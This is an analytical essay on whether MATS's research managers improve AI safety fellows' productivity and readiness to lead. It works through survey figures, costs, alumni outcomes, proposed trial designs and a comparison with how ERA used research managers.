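Of the 63 fellows, 56 completed the final survey, and 92% of those had met a research manager at least once. The averages seem to include the four or five who hadn't. For one question, MATS gives a total of $95,810 and an average of $1,711, which implies 56 respondents. If those four or five all answered zero, the average among the others would be about $1,860, so including them makes little difference.

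The number of mentors who answered is less clear. Dividing totals by averages in the same way suggests about 15. The cohort had 20 or 23 mentors (the retrospective gives both numbers), and some of them had no research manager. If 15 answered, each mentor accounts for about 7% of any result.

MATS borrowed questions from Lynette Bye, a productivity coach who runs Effective Altruism Coaching and had put them to her own clients. Three of the questions matter most here:

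- By what percentage did research management change the amount you accomplished during MATS?
- How many more productive hours did you have over the ten weeks because of your meetings with the manager?
- Suppose you had received a grant instead of all those meetings. How large would it have to be for you to value the two equally, knowing what you know now?

All three questions ask people to imagine a programme they didn't attend. MATS had no comparison group, because it gave nearly everyone a manager and didn't choose the exceptions at random. Bye had no comparable group either. When a reader suggested a randomised trial, she replied that she took on every client she thought she could help.

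Fellows also had some reason to be generous. Many had met the same friendly person every week for ten weeks, and MATS could tell who gave which answer because it compared each fellow's ratings from the start and end of the programme. But the response rate was 89%, so MATS can't have heard only from enthusiasts.

### The answers

The table compares the winter results with those for Scholar Support, the optional coaching that research managers replaced. MATS had asked most of the same questions the previous summer, but only to fellows who had used Scholar Support.

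| | Scholar Support users, summer 2023 | Fellows, winter 2023–24 | Mentors, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recommend it (average out of 10) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Net promoter score | +28 | +23 | +7 |
| Extra work accomplished, median | not reported | 10% | 10% |
| Extra work accomplished, mean | not reported | 14% | 12% |
| Extra productive hours, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Extra productive hours, mean | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
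| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Equivalent grant, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |

The net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend something, minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. Among 56 fellows, a score of +23 means that about 13 more people gave the high answers than the low ones. Among 15 mentors, a score of +7 means a difference of one person. If a single mentor had answered 9 instead of 8, the mentors' score would have doubled, so the gap between the two groups is weak evidence of a real difference.

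Both groups liked MATS as a whole better than they liked research management. The programme scored +74 with fellows and +37 with mentors. The median fellow said that research management contributed a "small portion" of the value, as did seminars and workshops, while mentorship and the office each contributed a "significant portion". "Small portion" can sound more dismissive than fellows meant it to be. One fellow who chose it also found the manager surprisingly useful and wished they'd had one during their doctorate.

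Individual experiences varied a lot around these averages. One experienced researcher working alone didn't think the meetings were a good use of time, and got little from them beyond ideas for the research plan. Another fellow credited their manager with resolving serious problems within their group and shaping their career. A third had a manager who kept asking what exactly was slowing them down. While answering, the fellow realised they were almost constantly short of sleep, which a mentor is unlikely to discover in a half-hour meeting about experiments.

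All but one mentor wanted to keep the same research manager for the extension or a future cohort, and the exception wanted to try someone with a different working style. MATS also asked mentors to rate the time they spent dealing with their manager, where 5 meant it was about as valuable as whatever they would otherwise have done and 10 meant at least ten times as valuable. The average was 7.3. If each step up the scale multiplies the value by the same amount, that is roughly three times as valuable, though few mentors are likely to have calculated their ratings this way.

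The main suggestion, made by 40% of the mentors who had a research manager, or about six people, was that managers develop more research experience. All but one were happy with the amount of time the manager spent on their stream, so they seem to have wanted better-informed help rather than more of it. MATS responded by promising to make research experience a key factor when it hired more managers that summer. Its current advertisement is less strict about this. Other complaints were that one manager couldn't answer a fellow's questions about applying for the extension and that another didn't ask the mentor for feedback on fellows often enough.

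### Did research managers do better than Scholar Support?

The two services look very similar from the user's side. The median user of Scholar Support gained eight productive hours in eight weeks and the median fellow in winter gained ten in ten weeks, an hour a week in both cases. The mean grant was much higher for Scholar Support, but a single answer of $40,000 accounts for much of the difference.

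More fellows benefited in winter, when the meetings were compulsory. Fellows reported about 1,200 extra hours in winter and 658 in summer, from cohorts of almost the same size, but the summer total seems to come from only about 30 of the 49 users. If the other 19 gained as much as those who answered, the summer total would have been around 1,080 hours, and in a shorter programme. The near-doubling in reported hours may therefore be mostly due to missing answers rather than compulsory meetings. On that assumption, the fellows' answers give hardly any reason to prefer one model to the other, so the case for replacing Scholar Support depends on what mentors gained.

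### Could the mentor have given the same help?

A research manager adds little if the mentor would have done the same things anyway. MATS therefore also asked fellows how much of the value they got from their manager their mentor could have provided, given the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to spend that time if asked.

MATS counted the manager as an improvement when the mentor could not or would not have replaced them. Only 7% of fellows (about four people) thought their mentor probably or certainly would have stepped in and done the manager's job better. Having a manager may have done these fellows some harm by giving them a substitute for a mentor they could have learned more from.

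The mentors' own answers are less favourable to the managers. Every mentor who responded thought they could have provided some of the value themselves, and 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have found the time. In those cases the manager mostly saved the mentor's time. A mentor who took on an extra half hour of work a week for each of three fellows would have spent 15 hours over the programme. If a little under half of mentors saved 15 hours and the rest saved a few, the average would be close to the 8.9 hours that mentors reported, so the answers are at least consistent.

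MATS gives several reasons to have managers even when the mentor is willing to help. Some mentors work remotely and can't see how a fellow is doing. Fellows may be reluctant to ask for help, so a mentor who would give it "if asked" may never do so. Managers also let mentors spend less time on each fellow, so mentors can take more fellows or do more research. This last argument was weaker in 2024 than it may be now, because funding limited cohort size and most mentors got fewer fellows than they wanted.

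Fellows whose mentors were least available may have gained the most from research managers. One fellow whose mentor knew the project only in outline said they still got enough guidance from another fellow and their research manager. In the summer survey, fellows who credited less of the programme's value to their mentor also tended to report more productive hours from Scholar Support coaching. Coaches may have filled a gap, or fellows who got less from their mentors may just have had more credit left to give to everyone else.

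### Ten extra hours or 10% more work?

A fellow who works 40 hours a week for ten weeks works 400 hours. The median gain was ten productive hours, or 2.5% of that, but the median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more, which would take 40 extra hours at the same pace. The mean gain was 21 hours, about 5% of the programme, but the mean gain in work accomplished was 14%. Across all 56 fellows, the hours add up to about three additional fellowships and the percentages to nearly eight. MATS described the two questions as "functionally similar", so the difference needs an explanation.

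Better choices could explain how 2.5% more hours led to 10% more work. A fellow who drops a pointless experiment after talking to the manager gets more done in the same hours. Each hour would need to be about 7% more useful, which over ten weeks is like saving three or four working days. Avoiding one dead end could easily save that much time.

Results from Bye's coaching give this explanation some support. In an annual survey for Effective Altruism Coaching, clients mentioned better prioritisation as a benefit more than twice as often as working more. In an earlier impact report, the average gain was 16 productive hours a month, but clients quite often claimed to have doubled their output. Few people could double their output with 16 extra hours unless they also changed what they worked on for the rest of the month.

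Another possibility is that 400 is the wrong number to divide by, because people rarely count every hour at work as productive. Bye's clients reported an average of 97 productive hours in the month before coaching, or about 22 a week. If MATS fellows counted the same way, they would have had about 224 productive hours in the programme, and ten more would be a gain of 4.5%. That would explain about a quarter of the gap. Explaining all of it would require fellows to have averaged only ten productive hours a week, which is hard to believe of people who had given up a job or a term of study to be there.

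The mentors' answers fit together on a similar reading. Mentors reported a median gain of four hours and 10% more accomplished. Four hours is a tiny share of a full-time job over a winter, but mentors spent a median of only two hours a week communicating with each fellow. A mentor with two or three fellows might have spent 40 to 60 hours on MATS altogether. Four hours is 7% to 10% of that, so mentors were probably thinking of their work for MATS and not of everything they did that winter.

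People may also have written 10% to mean "a bit". A fellow has done the programme only once, so would find it very hard to tell whether a manager had made them 3% or 10% more productive. Hours are a little easier to estimate, because a fellow can think of particular occasions, such as an afternoon they would otherwise have spent setting up cloud computing.

Bye tried to check her clients' estimates by asking 24 of them for their total productive hours before and after coaching. The totals rose by an average of 28 hours a month, close to the 25 that clients in a larger, partly overlapping group had attributed to coaching. The agreement is encouraging, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 40 hours to a gain of 130, and only two clients had tracked their time in both months. People also tend to hire a coach when work is going badly, so some would have recovered without one. MATS didn't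 ask fellows for their total hours, so the same check isn't possible for research managers. A typical gain of between 3% and 10% seems reasonable, but the upper end depends on managers having improved fellows' decisions as well as their working hours.

### Does the value cover a manager's pay?

The grant question allows a rough comparison of costs and benefits. A manager with six fellows, the number Filan suggested, would have two mentors, since the winter cohort had about three fellows per mentor. At the mean values, the fellows' meetings would be worth 6 × $1,711, or $10,266, and the mentors' share would be worth 2 × $5,900, or $11,800, for a total of about $22,000.

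At MATS's 2026 rates for Berkeley, a research manager earns $25,000 to $35,000 over ten weeks. On these figures, that is $3,000 to $13,000 more than fellows and mentors thought the help was worth. To break even, a manager would need seven fellows if paid at the bottom of that range and nine or ten if paid at the top, with proportionally more mentors.

That result depends on several assumptions, and some of them push it a long way in one direction or the other:

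- The calculation compares answers from 2024 with pay from 2026. Wages and prices have risen since, and so may the value people would put on the help.
- It leaves out payroll taxes, office space and the weeks between cohorts, all of which make a manager more expensive.
- It charges a manager's whole salary to six fellows and two mentors. At Holmes's rate, six fellows take only nine hours a week, which would cost about $5,600 to $7,800. If the manager's other work for MATS is worth what it costs, the fellows' answers alone cover the rest.
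- It uses means, which a few large answers can pull up. With the medians, the total is only $12,000.
- It assumes people can put a price on this at all.

The last assumption is the weakest. Effective Altruism Coaching asked clients what size of grant would have been as valuable as four coaching sessions, and what they would have paid for the same sessions out of their own pocket. The average answers were $6,857 and $774. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, and a single $100,000 answer raised the grant average by about $1,700. The median grant was only about $1,000. But it's easier to name a large sum when somebody else would be paying it, and MATS asked only about grants. A fellow on the $4,800 monthly stipend of the time might have hesitated to spend $1,711 of it on a research manager.

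The answers also suggest that fellows valued more than the extra hours. Those who reported extra productive hours valued them at an average of $160 each, more than five times the $30 an hour their stipend paid. For mentors, the figure was $690 an hour. Some people reported no extra hours but still named a sum above zero, presumably for career advice, reassurance or better decisions.

MATS employs research managers because it wants useful research and more people able to do it, and most of that benefit goes to people other than the fellows. A fellow who values the meetings at $1,000 may have avoided a mistake that would have cost a funder far more, or may have had pleasant conversations that improved nothing. A shortfall of a few thousand dollars is therefore a poor reason to stop hiring managers, although it does show that the people they help wouldn't obviously pay for them.

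### Is a manager worth one extra fellow?

Filan estimates a manager's value in fellows' output rather than dollars. In MATS's recruitment post, he quotes an average gain of 18% in work done. With six fellows per manager, the gains add up to 108% of one fellow's output, so a manager adds about as much as an extra fellow would. Filan thinks it plausible, but not obvious, that the numbers can be taken at face value.

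The 18% is hard to trace because Filan doesn't name the survey or cohort. The published winter results give a mean of 14% and a median of 10%. The retrospective also reports an average of 18%, but for how much mentors thought the programme had improved their own mentoring. Filan's number most likely comes from a later survey that MATS used internally. If so, fellows may have come to value managers more as the job developed. Until MATS publishes the question and the number of respondents, the winter figures are better to use.

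The choice makes a large difference:

| Assumed gain per fellow | Where it comes from | Total for six fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Filan's figure | 1.08 fellows |
| 14% | Winter survey, mean extra work | 0.84 |
| 10% | Winter survey, median extra work | 0.60 |
| 5.25% | Winter survey, mean of 21 hours out of 400 | 0.32 |
| 2.5% | Winter survey, median of 10 hours out of 400 | 0.15 |

The median describes a typical fellow, but the mean is the right figure for a total because it reflects the large gains of a few fellows. This puts a manager's total contribution between about a third of a fellow and a little over one. If each fellow gained 10%, a manager would need ten fellows to add the equivalent of one more, and would then have less time for each.

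If money were the only limit, funding another fellow would be better value than hiring a manager who added the equivalent of a third of one. Another fellow costs roughly as much as a manager, since ten weeks of the current stipend and a $1,000 weekly computing budget come to about $25,000, before housing and meals. MATS also said in 2024 that the applicants it only just rejected were generally quite talented.

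But an extra fellow also needs a mentor. When MATS asked mentors what they would give up by taking one more fellow, 95% said progress on their own projects and 20% said time for their other fellows. A research manager adds to output without taking up mentors' time, and even saves them some. This is the best argument for Filan's conclusion, and it holds even if the figure is well below 18%. It is strongest when a programme has money but too few mentors, and weakest when mentors want more fellows than the programme can afford, as they did at MATS that winter.

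Adding 108% of a fellow's output also affects the future supply of research leads differently from adding a fellow. An extra fellow goes home with a project of their own, a mentor's reference and new contacts, and might lead a team in a few years. A manager who helps six existing fellows each get somewhat more done adds to the supply only if that help makes one of them more likely to become a lead, and Filan's calculation doesn't include that effect.

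### What MATS asked about readiness to lead

MATS measured output and satisfaction but did not ask whether research managers had made fellows more ready to lead. Fellows did rate their research taste at the start and end of the programme, on the scale that runs up to being able to lead a research team, and the average rose by 1.35 points. These ratings could have helped answer the question, but MATS did not ask how much of the rise was due to managers or compare the fellows of different managers. It also asked mentors what their fellows could achieve within a year, again without relating the answers to research management.

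The closest thing to a comparison is between the summer and winter cohorts. Mentors rated their fellows' research taste at an average of 7.1 out of 10 in summer, under Scholar Support, and 7.2 in winter, with research managers. Technical skill went from 7.0 to 7.4 and knowledge of the field from 6.7 to 6.9, so taste rose least of the three. The winter cohort had different fellows and many new mentors, and MATS had described the points on the summer scale slightly differently. These differences could easily have hidden a small effect, but were less likely to hide a large one.

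MATS's own account of how people become research leads gives the main role to mentors, calling research under an experienced mentor "a crucial input to the development of research leads". A manager could still help by making the mentor's time more useful, and several mentors said this had happened. Some fellows came to their mentors with a sensible plan for the rest of the programme. One mentor found it easier to set a direction after hearing from the manager how the fellow felt about the project, but thought they would probably have chosen the same direction later anyway. This saved the fellow time, although it's less clear that the fellow learned anything about choosing a direction.

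For a future lead, it also matters whether the gains last without the manager. In Bye's annual survey of her Effective Altruism Coaching clients, current and recent clients reported an average of 26 extra productive hours a month, while those who had stopped at least a month earlier reported 11. The two groups contained different people, only eight in the first and 14 in the second. If research management works in a similar way, fellows keep perhaps two-fifths of the benefit as a habit or skill and lose the rest when the meetings stop. MATS surveyed its fellows at the end of the ten weeks, when most of them had yet to run a project without a manager.

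## MATS fellows who went on to lead projects

When the winter 2023–24 programme ended, mentors judged what 56 of its 63 fellows could achieve within a year. According to MATS, they thought 77% (about 43 fellows) could be first author of a paper at a top conference, 41% (about 23) could get a job offer from an AI laboratory's safety team, and 16% (about nine) could found an AI safety research organisation. Of these, only founding an organisation clearly involves leading. Nine founders from one cohort would be a lot for a field that MATS then estimated had about 500 technical researchers.

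But a mentor can think a fellow could found an organisation without expecting them to try. The mentors were also judging people they had picked themselves, and probably couldn't tell a future lead from a strong researcher very reliably. When MATS (2026) analysed mentors' evaluations of later cohorts, a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation. A mentor who liked one thing about a fellow's work tended to rate everything else highly too.

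Fellows' self-ratings rose most for breadth of knowledge (1.93 points on a 10-point scale), then technical depth (1.53) and research taste (1.35). Taste probably improved more slowly because a fellow can read widely in ten weeks but may need a failed project or two to learn when to give up.

### The extension and the months after it

MATS intends the extension to be a step towards working alone. On its programme page, it invites applications from fellows who have shown "promise as independent researchers". In spring 2024 it accepted 36 of 50 applicants for a four-month extension. The extension had little formal structure, and mentors usually met fellows less often than before.

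The fellows welcomed the freedom, but they mostly used it to finish projects they had already started. In *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, they describe the main phase as the time for getting to know the field and starting a project, and the extension as the time for completing experiments and writing papers. About three-quarters published something, and more than half of those had a paper accepted at a conference. So the extension gave them practice at running a project without much supervision, but perhaps little practice at choosing a new one.

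Research managers were more useful at this stage than in the main phase, largely because mentors were less involved. One fellow, Roman, said his manager had helped him "mature as a researcher" and turn half-baked ideas into solid results. Few, if any, other fellows came closer to crediting a manager with improving their research judgement. Others needed very little help, and some junior fellows who had never had a manager weren't sure how to use one.

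About five months after the extension, MATS heard from 18 of the 36. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. One had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research. Nearly all the fellows who answered an earlier survey had hoped to join an existing safety organisation, and many were aiming for a leading AI company. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so, though one person joined one in a technical role outside safety.

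These results came about nine months after the mentors' predictions and look much weaker. One in 18 (6%) was a founder, whereas mentors thought 16% were capable of becoming one. But the two groups don't fully match, because half the extension fellows didn't reply and anyone who went straight from the main phase into a job wouldn't have been in the extension. Some careers also took longer to get started. Sara Price, who told MATS that the extension was the most valuable part of the program, now works at Anthropic, and Kidd names her as someone who might not have been hired without MATS.

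Six of the 18 were doing independent research. They were technically already research leads, but most had probably wanted a job, and working alone gives no practice in directing others.

In August 2026, MATS announced the MATS Residency, which will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. One of its three tracks is for people founding a new research agenda or organisation. Another is a two-year staff post for researchers who need an institution where they can develop their own agenda. MATS evidently thinks some capable researchers need more than a fellowship and an extension before they can lead.

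### What MATS counts

MATS now reports on its home page that 75% of alumni from before 2026 are working in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier in 2026, it reported 80% for alumni who finished before 2025, and added that 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. The later figure includes people who had only just finished, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that alumni are leaving the field.

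MATS gives no method or response rate for either figure. It did report a 46% response rate for its 2024 survey of alumni from the first four cohorts, in which 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either for an employer or independently. The true share of alumni doing such research would be between 36%, if no non-respondents were, and 90%, if all of them were.

None of these figures measures how many alumni lead teams or supervise other researchers. A junior engineer at a safety organisation counts the same as the person who runs it. The figure for founding a start-up comes closest to measuring leadership, but it leaves out alumni promoted to lead a team elsewhere and includes founders who manage the finances while someone else directs the research.

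MATS publishes the names of its mentors, so it would be fairly easy to count the fellows who later became mentors there. At least two of the 16 new mentors in winter 2023–24, Jesse Hoogland and Jessica Rumbelow, had been fellows. Counting such mentors across all cohorts would show how often MATS produces people who can supervise others.

### Founders with and without a research manager

Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without the programme. Hoogland co-founded Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. He thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

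Both men were fellows before MATS had research managers, so they did not have a research manager's help there. They are also the founders MATS tends to mention. When it advertised its summer 2026 cohort, it listed Apollo and Timaeus first among start-ups founded by alumni.

The co-founder of Decode Research had a research manager, because every extension fellow in spring 2024 had one. MATS doesn't report what, if anything, the co-founder thought the manager contributed, so the case shows only that someone with a research manager went on to co-found an organisation.

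Dan Valentine was a fellow under Ethan Perez in summer 2023 and is now a researcher at Anthropic, though his title doesn't show whether he leads a team. On MATS's page about that cohort, he credits Perez with giving good advice on research direction, getting the fellows access to models and computing, and introducing them to future collaborators. Research managers now help with computing and introductions, so a fellow in the same position today might credit the manager with these and the mentor only with the advice. That fellow would be no readier to lead than Valentine was, unless the mentor spent the time saved on more advice.

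### Comparing cohorts

MATS introduced research managers in the main phase in January 2024, and its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 allows a rough comparison of fellows from before and after. The table combines the main phase and extension of each cohort, using the results MATS published for 106 respondents.

| Cohort | Managers in the main phase? | Respondents | Published since MATS | Paper at a top conference |
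|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | No | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Yes | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Summer 2024 | Yes | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Yes | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | Yes | 33 | 36% | 18% |

The first two rows are weak evidence that research managers help fellows publish. The share with a top conference paper more than doubled, even though the winter fellows had less time to write one, and 70% is close to the 77% that mentors had predicted. But with ten people in each group, a gap at least this large would appear by chance nearly one time in five. In the later cohorts, all of which had managers, the share fell back to its starting level and then below it, mainly because recent fellows had hardly had time to publish.

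The data may have problems too. The same table lists all 18 respondents from the latest extension as working at a frontier laboratory and 94% as working at an AI safety organisation, which is hard to believe. In its commentary, MATS puts the share at safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more across cohorts. MATS also treats missing answers as "no", so a fellow who skipped the question about papers would count as having none.

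A comparison of founders has the opposite problem, because the best-known ones attended MATS before it had research managers. These early alumni have had longer to found organisations, so managers could wrongly appear to make fellows less likely to do so. Kidd says new organisations and leading roles typically take 6 to 18 months to appear after MATS, and a start-up needs longer than that to become well known.

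The field has also clearly grown a lot since early 2024, when it had 500 technical researchers. Kidd later estimated 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the later one seems to include people who don't do research. Growth creates more teams for alumni to lead, but it may also give them less reason to start their own. A fellow who wants to test models for deception can now apply to Apollo, while in 2022 there were few places to do that work.

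MATS has also become more selective. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, and made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants, or roughly 5%, for summer 2026. If the stricter process picks more people who would have become leads anyway, later cohorts will produce more leads even if their managers have no effect.

Mentors' ratings can't correct for this. Across the four cohorts from summer 2024 to early 2026, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. MATS takes this as a sign that changes to selection made little difference, though mentors may just have come to expect more. All four cohorts had research managers, so the ratings can't be used to compare fellows with and without one. Future counts of founders will be even harder to interpret, because MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

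### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

A better comparison would use people who applied at the same time. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Thomas-Walters was struck that 30% of MATS alumni in the 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field anyway.

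Thomas-Walters suggests a regression discontinuity design, which would compare applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. If two applicants were almost equally promising and only one got in, a difference in their later careers is more likely to come from the programme. The main outcome would be whether someone was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, which researchers could often check from public profiles without a survey. Programmes already hold past application scores, so they could do much of this now if they had applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data. Most cohorts are small, so several programmes would need to pool their results.

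One reader who had rated hundreds of applicants to similar programmes said that, in their experience, the top three people in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined and are rarely close to the cut-off. If future research leads are mostly people whom any programme would accept, researchers would learn little about them by studying borderline applicants.

One comparison in biomedicine did measure leadership. The Markey Scholars award funded young biomedical researchers for up to seven years, from their postdoc into their first faculty job. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006) compared the careers of 113 award holders with those of 63 top-ranked candidates and 64 others described as competitive, none of whom had won the award. It covered up to ten years after their first professional post.

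| | Markey Scholars | Top-ranked candidates | Competitive candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to tenure, if in academia | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Full professors, if in academia | 51% | 11% | 12% |
| R01 grants | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Years to first R01 grant | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Journal articles over 14 years, median | 36 | 30 | 34 |

The R01 is the standard research project grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Biomedical researchers widely treat a scientist's first R01 as the main sign of independence, so getting one is a reasonable equivalent of becoming a research lead.

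The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison group. Scholars won twice as many R01 grants as the competitive candidates, but only a fifth more than the top-ranked candidates, a difference that was not statistically significant. An evaluator who compared scholars only with the competitive candidates could have concluded that the award doubled the number of grants. MATS could overstate its own effect in the same way if it compared its fellows with all rejected applicants.

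Scholars got their first R01, a major NIH research grant, about a year and a half sooner than either comparison group. MATS aims for a similar benefit, so it could measure how long fellows take to go from application to leading their first project, and compare them with strong applicants who didn't get in.

Even the comparison with top-ranked candidates wasn't entirely fair. Interviewed years later, 61% of Scholars said they could already devise their own experiments before starting the postdoc, compared with 53% of the top-ranked candidates and 38% of the competitive ones. One Scholar thought the winners "would have done fine regardless". The award was also mostly money and protected time, so it resembles the MATS Residency more than a weekly meeting with a research manager.

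### Testing research managers separately

Comparing MATS fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place could show whether the programme works, but not how much its research managers contribute, because those applicants also miss out on the mentor, the stipend and the other fellows. To find out what managers add, a programme would have to give everyone the rest of the fellowship and vary only whether they have a manager.

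The Academy for Future Science Faculty ran a randomised trial in biomedicine of coaching added to ordinary mentoring. Because of the randomisation, neither group should have been systematically more ambitious or had better mentors. The trial is a closer model for research managers than the Markey evaluation, because both groups kept their mentoring and the extra help came from a person rather than a grant.

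MATS could give half its fellows the full weekly service and let the others book meetings when they wanted them, as fellows did under Scholar Support. Leaving half without any manager would be impractical, since managers also deal with expenses and keep mentors informed. The simplest approach would be to assign whole streams to one version or the other. If fellows in the same stream had different versions, the manager might still fix a problem with the mentor that affected all of them, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

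Testing whether the full service helps fellows become leaders would take years. Suppose 10% of fellows normally go on to lead a team within a few years, and the service raises that to 15%, an impressive effect. A trial would need about 680 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and more if it assigned whole streams rather than individual fellows. Recruiting them would take nearly four years even with three cohorts a year the size of summer 2026's, and MATS would then have to wait for their careers to develop.

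A smaller trial could use an earlier sign of readiness. In winter 2023–24, MATS paid alumni to grade fellows' research plans. At the end of the extension, it could ask each fellow to propose a new project without help from the mentor or manager. Outside researchers could then grade the proposals without knowing which service each fellow had received. A good proposal doesn't prove that someone can lead a team, but the exercise would test whether fellows can choose a question by themselves.

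## ERA and GovAI, where the manager carries more of the supervision

At MATS, mentors choose the fellows and judge their research, so a research manager gets little practice at either. Two other fellowships have given managers more of this work. At ERA, in Cambridge, England, managers chose the fellows, helped shape their proposals and then found them mentors. GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, involves managers in choosing fellows and projects but leaves most of the feedback on the research to mentors.

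### How ERA's managers chose fellows and projects

In 2023 ERA stood for Existential Risk Alliance, and its eight-week summer fellowship covered nuclear war, biosecurity and climate change as well as AI. It narrowed its focus to AI in 2024. ERA's founder, nandini (2023), writes in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* that a research manager led each subject and shaped its application process.

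Oscar Delaney, who managed the biosecurity fellows, reports in *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) that ERA received 631 applications for an expected 20 or so places. The manager for each subject interviewed the strongest applicants, 80 in all, for about half an hour each. The questions tested applicants' knowledge of the subject and their reasoning about unfamiliar problems. ERA gave the written application five-eighths of the weight and the interview three-eighths, and accepted 31 people. The interviews changed the ranking considerably, so a manager's judgement could decide whether someone got in.

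ERA accepted applicants who didn't have a mentor. Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman, who managed the fellows in technical AI safety and climate change, say in ERA's account of research management that this gave managers a lot to do before the fellowship started. The manager refined the proposal, worked out with the fellow how the research was supposed to reduce the risk, and looked for a suitable mentor. The mentor could then adjust the project's scope, discuss the subject with the fellow and comment on the results.

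Unlike at MATS, the manager picked the fellow first, often helped define the project, and then had to find a mentor willing to take the fellow.

When managers knew little about a fellow's topic, they started from the fellow's own proposal, asked open questions and sent the fellow to people who knew more. They asked, for example, what success would look like, who should be involved and why the project mattered. Written answers helped when a project changed direction, because the fellow could see which assumption had been wrong.

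### The hours a manager spent on one fellow

Räuker and Futerman also estimated how long each part of the job took. The table multiplies their weekly figures by eight.

| Task | Hours per fellow |
|---|---|
| Weekly meetings, 1 hour each | 8 |
| Preparing for the meetings, 30 minutes a week | 4 |
| Meetings about the project's purpose before the start | 1–3 |
| Reading documents about the project's purpose | 1–2 |
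| Feedback on drafts, important emails or faulty code | 0–4 |
| Feedback on the final work after the fellowship | 1–2 |
| Discussing ideas and careers | 0–8 |
| Chance conversations about work | 0–8 |
| Messages on Slack | 0–4 |
| **Total** | **15–43** |

The weekly meetings and preparation total 12 hours. Holmes's time at MATS would also total 12 hours over eight weeks, but ERA's meetings were twice as long.

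The written feedback and the work on the project's purpose bring the total to between 15 and 23 hours. The remaining time, up to 20 hours per fellow, was conversation. Managers who worked in the office had far more of these conversations than those who worked remotely. Some fellows said informal conversations were their most valuable contact with managers, even though this may look like the easiest part to cut.

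These estimates leave out hiring. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that ERA was a project of, advertised the manager's job in February. *The Existential Risk Alliance is hiring multiple Cause Area Leads* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) describes a job of about ten hours a week until the end of June, then 15 hours a week during the fellowship for managers who came to Cambridge and five for those who worked remotely. That is up to 200 hours before the fellows arrived and at most 120 while they were there. ERA apparently expected managers to spend more time choosing fellows, projects and mentors than supporting the research.

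Seven people managed the 31 fellows, so each had four or five. By Räuker and Futerman's estimates, managing that many would have taken 7 to 20 hours a week during the fellowship. Fifteen hours was therefore a reasonable allowance for a manager in the office, but five hours would have covered only the basic meetings and preparation for about three fellows.

### What ERA's fellows said about their managers

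ERA surveyed its fellows anonymously at the end of the fellowship, and most of them replied. Räuker and Futerman, who had done the job they describe, report themes rather than scores and warn that fellows with more critical views may have been less likely to answer. Their account is therefore a better guide to the kinds of help and complaints that came up than to how common each was.

Fellows liked managers who were easy to reach and took the initiative, and much of the value came from having someone question their plans. Setting goals for the following week could expose a bad assumption. For example, one plan assumed that a software library included an implementation that turned out not to exist.

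Fellows disagreed about how much a manager needed to know about their subject. Some said their manager's knowledge had profoundly shaped the project, while others had less use for it. Even though the programme gave managers this much influence, most fellows found it considerably more valuable to discuss the content of their research with their mentor than with their manager.

Some fellows thought the managers were too junior. Räuker and Futerman suggest this may have contributed to a feeling that parts of the programme could have been more professional. They mention urgent last-minute messages and the lack of a standard way to approach possible mentors. A more senior researcher might have been able to ask a few colleagues to mentor.

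One fellow and their manager had different levels of ambition for the project, but this caused no major problems. It is unclear from the account which of them was more ambitious. Some other fellows wished they had been reminded more often of their original, ambitious goals. A cautious manager who helps write the proposal could shrink a project before the mentor sees it, and a fellow new to research might assume that this was good advice. Another fellow felt that their manager wasn't very invested in the project, apparently because the two saw the world differently.

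In a separate summary of its 2023 programme, ERA reports that fellows rated their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 and their gain in research skills at 7.1. Many wanted more training in the methods their projects required. MATS fellows also reported a larger gain in breadth of knowledge than in research taste, so having a manager closer to the research doesn't obviously prevent knowledge from growing more than research ability.

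### From Cause Area Lead to research manager

ERA first advertised the job as "Cause Area Lead". In the effective altruism movement, a cause area is a broad problem to work on, such as nuclear war. The advertisement asked for a strong background in the subject, contacts in the field and experience evaluating research proposals or grant applications, but not for experience managing people. It also said that a manager might have to mentor fellows directly if their mentors became unavailable.

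In a footnote to the complaints about junior managers, Räuker and Futerman say they think the original title may have attracted different people than "Research Manager" would have. They also say that more senior people might not have wanted the job anyway. The terms probably mattered more than the title, since a few months of part-time work at £25 an hour is unlikely to tempt someone who already runs a research team.

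ERA now lists 16 research managers across three programmes. At least four have doctorates, and one has been a fellow at both MATS and ERA. Some also have research jobs elsewhere, including at RAND, a large policy research organisation. One advantage of part-time work may be that ERA can hire people who are still doing research. But Räuker and Futerman warn that new managers often go wrong by trying to fit management in between their other commitments.

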